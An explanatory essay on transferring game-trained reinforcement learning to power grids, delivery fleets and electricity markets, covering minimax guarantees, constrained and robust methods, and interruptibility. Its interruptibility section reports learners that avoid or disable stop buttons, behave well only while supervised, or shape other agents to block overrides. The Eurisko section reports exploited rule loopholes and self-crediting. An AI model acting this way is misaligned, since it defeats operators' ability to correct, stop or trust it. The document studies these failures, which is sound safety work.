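# Risks of Moving Policies Learned in Adversarial Games into Power Grids, Logistics and Markets

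## What is carried from games into grids, logistics and markets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score its designers define. The method became famous through games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in January 2019 other DeepMind software beat leading players of the computer war game StarCraft II. Engineers have since proposed the same methods, and in some places used them, for power grids, cooling plants, delivery fleets, warehouses and bidding in electricity markets. Behavior that wins a game may harm the people these systems serve. How much harm it does depends largely on what was transferred from the game to the real system, and "transfer" can mean several different things.

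### How the learning works

At each step, the program receives a description of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the program receives a reward. The program's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of Go or a simulated week on a power grid.

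Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of what training tries to maximise. It starts from the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. $G$ varies by chance between episodes, so the policy is trained to maximise the average $G$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a loss one day ahead counts for about 6 per cent of the same loss now. Anything the designers left out of the reward, such as a driver's unpaid hour, does not affect $G$.

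A policy fails constantly at the start of training, so nearly all training takes place in a simulator. For Go, the simulator is the rulebook written in code, and it is exact. Game programs also rely on self-play, in which a policy trains by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile of the company, one DeepMind program became the strongest chess player in history after nine hours of self-play. Chess and Go are adversarial, or zero-sum, games, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

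### Three systems that share out something scarce

A resource-allocation system determines who gets how much of something limited, when, and by what route. The running examples are a power grid, a delivery fleet and an electricity market. In each, the operator is the person or body responsible for the real system.

A power grid's operator is its control-room staff, who keep every line below the load at which it overheats, hold the voltage in a safe range and match generation to consumption. They cannot send electricity from a chosen plant to a chosen town, because current spreads over all the available lines. When one line drops out, its load shifts to the others and may overload them in turn, and a chain of such failures ends in a blackout. Staff have two main remedies. A topology action reroutes power by switching connections in a substation or on a line, and it costs almost nothing. Redispatch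 means paying power plants to change their output. It is expensive, partly because it disrupts the business of the firms that run the plants (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025, *RL2Grid*). Academics and grid companies built RL2Grid together as a set of test tasks for learning programs.

A delivery fleet has a fixed number of vans, drivers and hours, and a dispatcher decides which parcels go in which van and which ones wait. A bad decision may make a customer wait at home for nothing or a driver work past the end of a shift, without the harm ever appearing in the company's accounts.

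In an electricity market, generating companies offer power at stated prices. The market's administrator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand, and in many markets the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Either the administrator or a bidder could use a learning program, and the bidder's profit would come from what others pay for power.

### A policy, an algorithm or a framing

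The most literal kind of transfer, running a trained policy unchanged in a new setting, is impossible between a board game and a power grid. A Go policy takes in a board position and returns a point on the board, so it has no input for the load on a power line. Even small changes within a game caused trouble for programs of the 2010s. In a sceptical essay, *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2019) noted that the StarCraft program beat humans on one map with one type of character, did worse on other maps, and needed retraining from scratch to change character. Hodson wrote that DeepMind's program for the Atari game Breakout would fail if the player's paddle were raised slightly. Training under more varied conditions can make a policy less brittle.

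Engineers can also make a shorter move by training a policy in a simulator of a grid and then connecting that same policy to the real grid. The risk is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in its training simulator and how it performs in the real system. The policy keeps all its learned behaviors, including any that worked only because the simulator was wrong.

Much more often, people carry over an algorithm, meaning the learning procedure without anything it has learned. Van der Sar and colleagues list AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, among several well-known algorithms that researchers have retrained on Grid2Op, a grid simulator from the French grid operator RTE. But AlphaZero did well in games under conditions that a grid may not meet. It plans by looking ahead through a model of its environment. That model is perfect in Go, whereas van der Sar and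 colleagues observe that an accurate one is often unavailable for other problems. A planner that searches a slightly wrong model will tend to favour actions that look good because of the error.

Marchesini and colleagues add that random fluctuations, distant goals and physical limits that a controller must never break remain obstacles despite success in games. So does the number of choices, since a single substation in their larger test grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. Retraining an algorithm on a simulator avoids using a game-playing policy to control a real system, but the resulting policy still faces the sim-to-real gap.

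The third thing people commonly carry over is the framing of a real problem as a game with a score, an opponent and a "game over". RTE's public contests for grid-control programs use all three, and each brings its own risk.

The score has to squeeze many interests into one number. In RL2Grid the reward at each step is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

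The first term rewards keeping the grid running, the second falls when lines are overloaded or drop out, and the third penalizes redispatch and energy lost in transmission. The designers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$. If $\eta$ is small, the policy loses little reward by disturbing the plants' owners. This leaves room for sacrificial tactics, in which the policy gives up its own assets or someone's service to improve the final score, just as good Go players routinely sacrifice stones.

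The "game over" rule can partly close that loophole. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), episodes in RTE's 2020 contest ended as soon as any consumption went unserved, so a program could not cut off one town and keep earning points. But real operators sometimes disconnect some customers on purpose to prevent a wider blackout, and a policy trained under this rule gets no practice in judging when that is right.

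One track of the same contest included a training opponent, a program that disturbs or attacks the simulated system while the policy learns. This one disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. RL2Grid explicitly uses its "opponent" to represent unforeseen events such as bad weather. Weather has no aims, and treating it as an enemy is likely to make the policy too cautious. The worry is greater if a person takes the opponent's place. A dispatcher who overrides the policy, or an administrator who caps a price, lowers its reward just as an enemy move would, and training may then favour ways around the intervention. In an electricity market, this can happen to a bidder even if the designers make no mistake, because the bidder does earn more when the administrator has to pay more.

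### Where the proposals came from

The ambition to apply game-playing AI to other fields predates its victories in games. Hodson reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, told a newspaper that a future general AI would master fields including energy, macroeconomics and financial systems. AlphaGo made this ambition seem practical. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped to run Google's data centres, recalls watching the 2016 match in the middle of the night and writing to Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder. The pitch to Google's managers showed a Go board beside a video-game controller and described cooling a data centre as "a very different game" of the same general kind, with a quantity to optimise, knobs to turn and limits to respect.

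This is a transfer of framing, and a fairly benign one, since Gao's version had no opponent. An engineer from the AlphaGo project joined the work. The first system only sent recommendations, which staff reviewed and carried out by hand. Direct control came later. Gao, who now sells such controllers, puts the pilot's energy saving at 40 per cent. Some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind had exaggerated its claims about the project.

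City A.M.'s *Google's DeepMind is in talks with National Grid to apply artificial intelligence* reports that Suleyman hoped to soon apply the data-centre technique to Britain's National Grid, the company that then balanced the country's electricity supply and demand. In March 2017 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind and National Grid were in talks. Hassabis said that it would be amazing to save 10 per cent of the country's energy use through optimisation, with no new infrastructure, in remarks reprinted in Environment + Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). The proposal was more modest than the headlines suggested. In IT Pro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*, a DeepMind spokesperson described predicting peaks in demand and supply so that the grid could use more renewable power, which would leave people in control of every switch.

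The talks seem to have produced no agreement. DeepMind turned to wind farms, and *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* (Witherspoon and Fadrhonc, 2019) describes its work with Google on 700 megawatts of wind power. Britain's grid operator later took up solar forecasting with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose co-founder had been a researcher at DeepMind, according to National Grid ESO's *Former DeepMind expert’s AI tool*. The work that followed the talks was mostly forecasting, so the British episode is poor evidence for or against using game-playing methods to control a grid.

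RTE went further towards control when it launched its contest series, Learning to Run a Power Network, in 2019. Marot and colleagues wrote that they wanted AI researchers to go "beyond well-studied game environments", citing work on Go, StarCraft and poker. RTE and its partners framed the problem themselves and invited people to bring algorithms. They still expected the industrial version to recommend actions to operators, much as the early cooling system did.

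### How games differ from the systems

Hodson called games "neat and contained", and most of the risks above arise where a grid, a fleet or a market lacks those qualities.

| | A board game such as Go | A grid, fleet or market |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and fully known | Equipment ages, new plants connect, regulators rewrite the rules |
| Restarts | Free; a program can lose millions of games in training | Nobody can take back a blackout or a missed delivery |
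| Information | Both players see the whole board | Meters fail, forecasts miss, rivals hide their costs |
| Winner | One, at the other side's expense | All sides can gain together, or lose together |
| Pieces | Expendable | Customers, drivers and other firms' plants |
| Third parties | None | People who never joined the game may pay for it |

Some games don't fit the middle column. StarCraft hides much of the map from each player, and early decisions have late effects, which is partly why DeepMind took it up. The lack of a single score is harder to fix by choosing a better game. Hodson gives the example of the climate, where one measure of success is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and another is an oil company's share price, and no formula reconciles the people who favor one with those who favor the other.

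Three questions need evidence. The first is whether a policy still performs well when it moves from a simulator, where failures had no real consequences, to a system whose rules and measurements keep changing. The second is whether the policy treats the operator as an enemy, either because the designers cast a person as the opponent or because the reward leads the policy to treat human intervention as an attack. The third is whether, when the policy gives something up for a better score, the loss falls on the firm that runs it or on customers, workers and other companies that had no say in the reward.

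## What game theory guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

A chess or Go program can safely treat its opponent as an enemy, thanks to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers zero-sum games with two players. Let $U(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's average score when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses policy $\pi_2$. Player 2's score is then $-U$. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the theorem in a form equivalent to this:

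$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} U(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} U(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v$$

In the left expression, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. In the middle expression, player 2 commits first. Committing first is a handicap for players who stick to fixed moves, since anyone who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses to paper. By the theorem, the handicap disappears once policies may choose moves at random. A player who picks each of the three moves with probability one third breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the policy. The number $v$ is the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

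A minimax policy has the best worst-case result over everything the opponent might do. It guarantees player 1 an average of at least $v$ against any opponent, and the program doesn't need to know anything about that opponent. In a balanced game this means not losing on average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits this guarantee for the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker, even without records of human games. Two minimax policies, one for each player, form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all of a player's equilibrium policies guarantee the same minimum average, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds.

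The floor does not guarantee a large win. The one-third policy only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. Some forms of self-play also fail to reach an equilibrium. Murphy notes that self-play provably reaches one in zero-sum games where both sides see everything, but that with hidden information, as in poker, simple self-play can cycle and produce policies that a good opponent easily beats. Other procedures fix this for two players, for example by training each policy against the average of the opponent's past play. The theorem applies to the game in the simulator, so the floor may not hold in a real system that has moves the simulator lacks.

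### Shared interests and third parties

Most dealings between a controller and the people around it are not zero-sum. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, is a standard example of a game that isn't. With Murphy's payoffs, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The total payoff therefore ranges from 0 to 12, and both drivers want to avoid the crash.

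The game has two equilibria without random choice, and in each, one driver stays on course while the other swerves. Suppose two companies train their programs separately, and each program learns to stay on course because its training partner always swerved. Both programs have learned an equilibrium policy, but they crash when they meet. An equilibrium policy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff, because that payoff depends on the other side playing the same equilibrium. A driver can still secure the best worst case, a payoff of at least 2, by always swerving, but that is a poor guarantee when both could get 6.

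Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium may be bad for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with Murphy's numbers, two players who both do what is best for themselves lose 3 each, when they could have lost only 1 each by cooperating.

The guarantee fails when there is a third player, even if the scores still add up to zero. An equilibrium protects each player against one other player changing policy, but not against two who change together. Any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a passive player whose score is minus the total of everyone else's. Electricity consumers are in roughly that position when generating companies bid against each other, because they pay but make no bids.

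Self-play may also fail to teach a program the conventions people use to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that there may be countless workable ways to cooperate on a task, of which people use only a few. A program that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however much computing power it had. They describe an earlier program that was superhuman at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but, in the full seven-player game, played poorly with partners other than itself. Control rooms and dispatch offices rely on such conventions, including which alarm to deal with first and who phones whom. Self-play does work in some games with many players, such as six-player poker, because they are hostile enough, but a power grid is not much like poker.

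### The operator as adversary: a worked example

Suppose a grid policy observes that a power line is nearing overload. It can rely on the control room to redispatch in time or hold back its own reserve, such as a charged battery. The loss from each choice, in arbitrary units, depends on what the control room does.

| | Operator helps | Operator works against the policy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
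| Rely on the operator | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold a reserve | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The minimax policy is to hold the reserve, because its worst case is 50, compared with 100 for relying on the operator. Choosing between the two at random does not help, because any chance of relying on the operator raises the worst case above 50.

Now suppose that the operator helps 95 per cent of the time. The average costs are

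$$\text{rely: } 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 100 = 14.5$$

$$\text{hold: } 0.95 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 50 = 40.5$$

The minimax policy costs nearly three times as much. If $p$ is the chance that help comes, holding the reserve is cheaper only when $40p + 50(1-p) < 10p + 100(1-p)$, or $p < 0.625$. An operator would have to fail or obstruct the policy more than three times in eight for the reserve to be cheaper.

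A company that could not survive a loss of 100 might reasonably hold the reserve anyway, paying 40.5 to rule out a loss that relying on the operator brings one time in twenty. Designers can account for this by building into the costs how much worse one large loss is than many small ones. Treating the operator as an opponent instead leaves out how often help comes, so the answer is the same whether the operator helps 95 per cent of the time or 5. The mistake can also persist, because a policy that never relies on help collects no data on how reliable the help is.

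### Cutting some customers to protect the rest

The other habit from games that needs a number on it is sacrifice. Suppose the grid is under strain and the chance of a general blackout is 3 per cent. Cutting off 200 megawatts of demand for an hour would lower it to 1 per cent. If the customers who lose power value it at 10,000 euros per megawatt-hour, the cut costs them

$$200 \text{ MW} \times 1 \text{ h} \times 10{,}000 \text{ euros per MWh} = 2 \text{ million euros}$$

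A policy rewarded only for keeping the grid running will always cut power to some customers if doing so raises the grid's chance of survival from 97 to 99 per cent. It would do the same for a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point, because its reward doesn't account for the people who lose power.

Counting those people changes the answer. The cut costs 2 million euros and prevents a blackout with probability 0.02, so it is worthwhile only if a blackout costs more than 100 million. For a blackout costing 300 million, the cut reduces the expected loss from 9 million euros to 5 million. For a local failure costing 50 million, it raises the expected loss from 1.5 million to 2.5 million, so the policy should not disconnect the customers.

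When real operators make such cuts, which engineers call load shedding, they follow rules on who loses power and when. Those rules matter because a total in euros doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose one plan gives two districts 24 and 20 hours of power in a day, and another gives each 22. Both add up to 44. Murphy contrasts this kind of sum with a fairness measure that multiplies the parties' results, on which the even split scores higher, 484 to 480. A policy that maximises the sum gains nothing from an even split, and if one district's feeder is always slightly cheaper to disconnect, the policy may disconnect that district every time.

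### Putting a limit on harm

One formal remedy takes the protected interest out of the score and sets a limit on it. A constrained decision process asks for the policy with the lowest task cost among those whose expected harm stays under a fixed budget. The usual way to train one turns the limit into a price. With $c_t$ for the task cost at step $t$, $d_t$ for the harm and $d_0$ for the budget, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) gives the problem as follows, leaving out discounting here:

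$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(c_t + \lambda d_t\right)\right] - \lambda d_0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of harm. During training, it rises while expected harm is over budget and falls while expected harm is under budget. Training is again a zero-sum game, now between the policy and the multiplier. Treating the multiplier as an adversary is harmless because it doesn't represent anyone's behaviour.

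In the blackout example, let the task cost be 1 for a blackout and 0 otherwise, and let harm be the megawatt-hours that customers lose. The cut lowers the expected task cost by 0.02 and adds 200 megawatt-hours of harm, so the policy stops making it once $\lambda$ passes 0.0001. If a megawatt-hour is worth 10,000 euros, that multiplier corresponds to a blackout cost of 100 million euros, the same threshold as before. The method lets a regulator state the limit in megawatt-hours a year, which is much easier to debate than a weight inside a reward function, but it still requires weighing one harm against another.

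The multiplier method has practical weaknesses that are serious for a system that has to learn on live equipment. The 2019 work warns that the method often breaks its limits during training, because the multiplier $\lambda$ may be too low at any given moment. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations to a multiplier that overshoots and swings back, and damped it with the kind of feedback rule that engineers use in thermostats. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show part of the cause: for a fixed policy the objective is a straight line in $\lambda$, so the exact best response is either zero or the largest value allowed. Researchers were still working on the swings in 2026.

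*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports that multipliers adjusted during training led to fewer and smaller violations than fixed ones. Early in training, though, the policy followed electricity demand closely but broke its temperature limits, and it stayed within them only later. Those early violations are acceptable in a simulator but would be a problem on a real plant.

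A budget on average harm also permits rare disasters. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), the policy trained with Stooke's method had an average safety cost of 13.72 per episode, but in the worst 1 per cent of episodes the cost was 83 or more. The paper's alternative lets the policy observe its remaining safety budget and react as it runs down. With this method, the average cost fell to 0.22 and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no safety cost, while the task score dropped only from 2.91 to 2.81. It therefore matters whether a limit on lost power applies to the average year or to every year.

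Setting the budget to zero can make a policy hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) did so on a set of robot tasks where earlier work had allowed a cost of 25, and the multiplier methods became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. RTE's contest also had a zero budget, enforced by the simulator, which ended an episode at the first unserved customer. A constraint, like a reward, covers only what its designers thought to include.

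### Treating nature as the opponent

Constraints guard against a score that leaves people out. They do little about a simulator that is wrong. For that, theorists use robust decision processes, in which the planner no longer assumes that it knows the probabilities of what happens next. It specifies a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible probabilities $P$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

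$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi, P)$$

Here $R$ is the expected discounted reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) develops the theory as a game between the planner and "nature", which stands for everything the planner does not control. The training opponents in grid simulators are a rougher version of the same idea.

A small example from those notes shows where the caution comes from. In the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and action 2 has the odds reversed. A planner who knows that $p$ is 0.9 takes action 1 and reaches the good state 90 per cent of the time. A robust planner who allows any $p$ from 0 to 1 faces a game like matching pennies. The best plan is then to choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which reaches the good state half of the time whatever $p$ is.

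Not knowing $p$ already cuts the guaranteed share to a half, which is a large loss, and assumptions made to simplify computation can lower it further. Robust problems are hard to solve in general. The standard assumption that makes them manageable is rectangularity, which in its strongest form allows the probabilities to take their worst values separately for every state and every action. In the example, both actions may then lead to the bad state, and the guaranteed share drops from a half to zero. On a grid, the same assumption would allow the worst possible storm in every situation the policy meets, independently of the others. Grand-Clément also covers milder models, including one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", but good policies are usually harder to compute without rectangularity.

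Evidence can keep a robust planner from being too cautious by narrowing the set of cases it plans for. If data show that $p$ lies between 0.8 and 1, action 1 guarantees 80 per cent, and the planner takes it without randomising. In the first worked example, a robust planner who allows any chance of the operator helping, from 0 to 100 per cent, will hold the reserve. One whose records put that chance between 90 and 100 per cent will rely on the operator, at a worst-case average cost of 19, compared with 41 for holding the reserve. Planning for the worst is reasonable when the list of bad cases is based on what equipment and people have been known to do.

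### When a learner gains by avoiding interruption

Guarantees about limits and worst cases don't account for a person who overrides the policy while it is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows when losing reward to overrides teaches a learner to avoid them.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns 0. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot does better by staying indoors. The designers still consider carrying more important, but the interruptions have unintentionally changed the task.

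Whether a robot learns this lesson depends on a detail of its algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic methods, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total discounted reward after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they nudge the entry towards a target built from the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma Q(s', a')$$

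In Sarsa's target, $a'$ is the action the robot takes next. If a person forces that action, its low value enters the table, and states where interruptions are common end up with low values too. Q-learning's target uses the best action in the table, even if the robot was stopped from taking it, so the interruption doesn't affect the learned values. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns the policy that would be best if no interruption ever came again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but their modified version, "Safe Sarsa", is. It replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

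Their proof that Sarsa fails uses an example small enough to check by hand, with a discount factor of 0.5. One action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption, so its total value is 1.8. A second action gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total value of 2 without interruptions, but it leads through a state where a person may force an action with a reward of 0. If the person interrupts at least half of the time, the second action's value falls below 1.75. Sarsa then chooses the first action and permanently avoids the person.

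The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The number of states must be finite and every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The learner must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the reward function must be correct from the start. The stop button must also sometimes fail, because a learner that people always stop in the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. This assumption is the hardest to accept in a control room. One schedule in the proof lets a press work with probability $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With $c$ set to 1 and a decision every five minutes, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after nine and a half years. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such slow schedules are designed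 for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice.

Their own objection concerns several systems learning at once. Two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which keeps Adam from braking. Using the 2016 method separately in each car would not prevent this, since Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The remedy is to drop interrupted experience from the training data, which requires every learner to detect when any of them has been interrupted. That would be difficult in a market, where rival bidders learn from each other's prices.

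Another gap is that a machine may be able to physically disable its own controls. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated robot could walk to its stop button and disable it. It learned to do this when trained with the button in use, because the detour reduced its reward less than the interruptions did. The proposed fix switches the robot to a virtual world when someone presses the button, so that its inputs show no interruption.

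*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on the exact objective it satisfies in the long run. Many people had attributed differences in that response to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take overrides fully into account, and so have an incentive to get round them. This bears on a question that the 2016 work left open.

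Langlois and Everitt tested learning algorithms with a supervisor who simulates the learner's policy before allowing it to act for real. In the real task, working as intended earned 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 3. If the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor caught it every time. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody was checking. A direct search method learned to work as intended in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is the better choice here even though it earns less, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

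Learners that ignore overrides can also ignore damage to themselves. In a second pair of tests, the learners that left their off switch alone also drank a bottle of whisky that made their later moves erratic, while the learners that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. These algorithms treat a person's override and damage to the machine the same way, as gaps between the action chosen and the action carried out. A controller that ignores overrides may therefore also ignore the wear it causes to its own valves.

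A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty for resisting the operator. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot make disobeying a shutdown command impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The stop command has to rank above every other objective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position from the engineering side, advising developers to build override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning.

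Rewarding a policy for needing few overrides can teach it to avoid the situations where overrides happen instead of doing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander this way, with a supervisor who stepped in only when it came down too fast near the ground, and it learned to stay away from the ground. An override shows that the policy should stop what it is doing but seldom shows what it should do instead, so many useless policies avoid overrides equally well. The lander did learn to land with the paper's own method, which keeps the policy close to an earlier one that can already do part of the task.

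Even a learner that accepts interruption may do badly once it has control again. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies carry a running memory of recent traffic. While a pilot or a safety system flies the drone, that memory keeps updating on manoeuvres the policy did not choose, and the risk of collision rises after the policy regains control. Policies that also received information about the interruption did better, and the best cut collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent. The 2016 theorem doesn't cover this problem, which arises after training and in a policy that did nothing to avoid interruption.

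## Experiments in games: costly tactics, hidden weaknesses and human partners

In theory, a program could sacrifice its own side or exploit a flaw in the score. Most experiments on whether programs actually find such tactics use games, where losing hurts nobody. One of the oldest cases is Eurisko, a heuristic-search program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. Eurisko altered designs by rules of thumb, tried them in simulation, and wrote new rules of thumb from whatever had won. Although it was not a reinforcement learner, it too worked to improve a simulated result and had no information about what the simulation was supposed to represent.

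### Eurisko and the ships that sank themselves

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament form of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and the fleets then fought in pairs. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that the battles needed little tactical skill, so fleet design usually decided the result. Lenat gave the program a conventional fleet of about twenty large ships, similar to most human entrants' fleets. Eurisko changed the fleet, tested it in simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and kept the features that won. Every morning Lenat removed rules that looked wrong and rewarded those that looked promising. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 per cent.

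Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In a typical battle it shrank from 96 ships to 81, then 70, then 46, while the enemy fleet went from 20 to 15, then 11, then 1. The tournament restored the winner's fleet to full strength before the next round, so losing 50 ships to destroy 19 did not weaken Eurisko in later battles.

Other features of the fleet exploited the rules more directly. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard, so the ship could fight on as before. Lenat wrote that such discoveries were loopholes in the rules and had little application to real naval design.

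The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's entry won again with a very fast fleet with no armour. The self-sinking tactic came from this second fleet. In *The Nature of Heuristics II*, Lenat says that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, and that one involved a damaged ship firing on itself and sinking so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility.

Lenat does not spell out the agility rule. The natural reading is that a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship:

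$$A_{\text{fleet}} = \min(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$$

Suppose a fleet has 90 ships with agility 6, and a hit reduces one of them to agility 1. The whole fleet's agility falls to 1. If the damaged ship sinks, the fleet's agility returns to 6 with 89 ships remaining. The player loses about 1 per cent of the fleet, and the calculation does not account for the crew.

The same arithmetic applies to any score that counts only the units remaining in it. For example, a delivery company that measures the share of accepted parcels arriving on time may have 90 out of 100 on time. If its program cancels the ten late parcels, the score rises to 100 per cent, but ten customers don't receive their parcels at all.

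The accounts disagree, so it is unclear how far to trust the story. In Pete's forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, players who checked the published rulebooks found no rule that let a ship scuttle itself. Pete suspected a referee's ruling on the day, and guessed that agility mattered because it helped a fleet choose the range at which it fought. Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft dated February 1982 that survives in an archive of Stanford computer files, would have let players abandon damaged ships. A reviewer's note in the draft counts only ships in the battle and reserve lines towards fleet agility. Under such rules, abandoning a crippled ship would have restored the fleet's agility without firing on it. The draft would also have charged the player the full original price of every abandoned ship, a sensible way to discourage the tactic. It does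 not show which rules the organisers adopted.

Nobody in these discussions has found a list of the 1982 fleet, though Pete and the hobby blog *Note to Self* (2025) both looked for one. According to the blog, there were three separate championships in 1981, of which Lenat won one, and the winners did not play each other. The 1981 fleet is much better documented. *HG Starships*, by Munn, Clark and colleagues, contains the fleet list that circulated on a players' mailing list. It has 75 armoured ships of 11,100 tons with an agility of only 2, which rules out later retellings in which a swarm of small, agile craft won that year.

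Accounts also differ on how Eurisko's tournament entries ended. In 1983 Lenat wrote that he was looking forward to that year's tournament. In an interview for Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), he said that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time.

The only evidence for the self-sinking ship is therefore one sentence by the program's author. The lopsided exchanges of 1981 and the crew trick are better supported, and they show much the same problem with scores that leave out losses. Players also found the main weakness without a computer. Lenat reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, and Housman's draft describes armoured "rocks" with nuclear missiles as the general winners of that season. The organisers' repairs are at least as instructive as the exploits, because they removed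 the tricks the organisers had seen, but a search of the new rules produced others within months. Johnson reports that the final rules came out only about a week before the 1982 event, which was enough time because Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still applied.

Eurisko's rules could also exploit its bookkeeping. The program gave each concept a number for its worth and recorded which rule of thumb had created it. According to Johnson, one rule's worth kept climbing during a run, although the rule did nothing useful, because it looked for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

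### Head-on gun passes in the AlphaDogfight Trials

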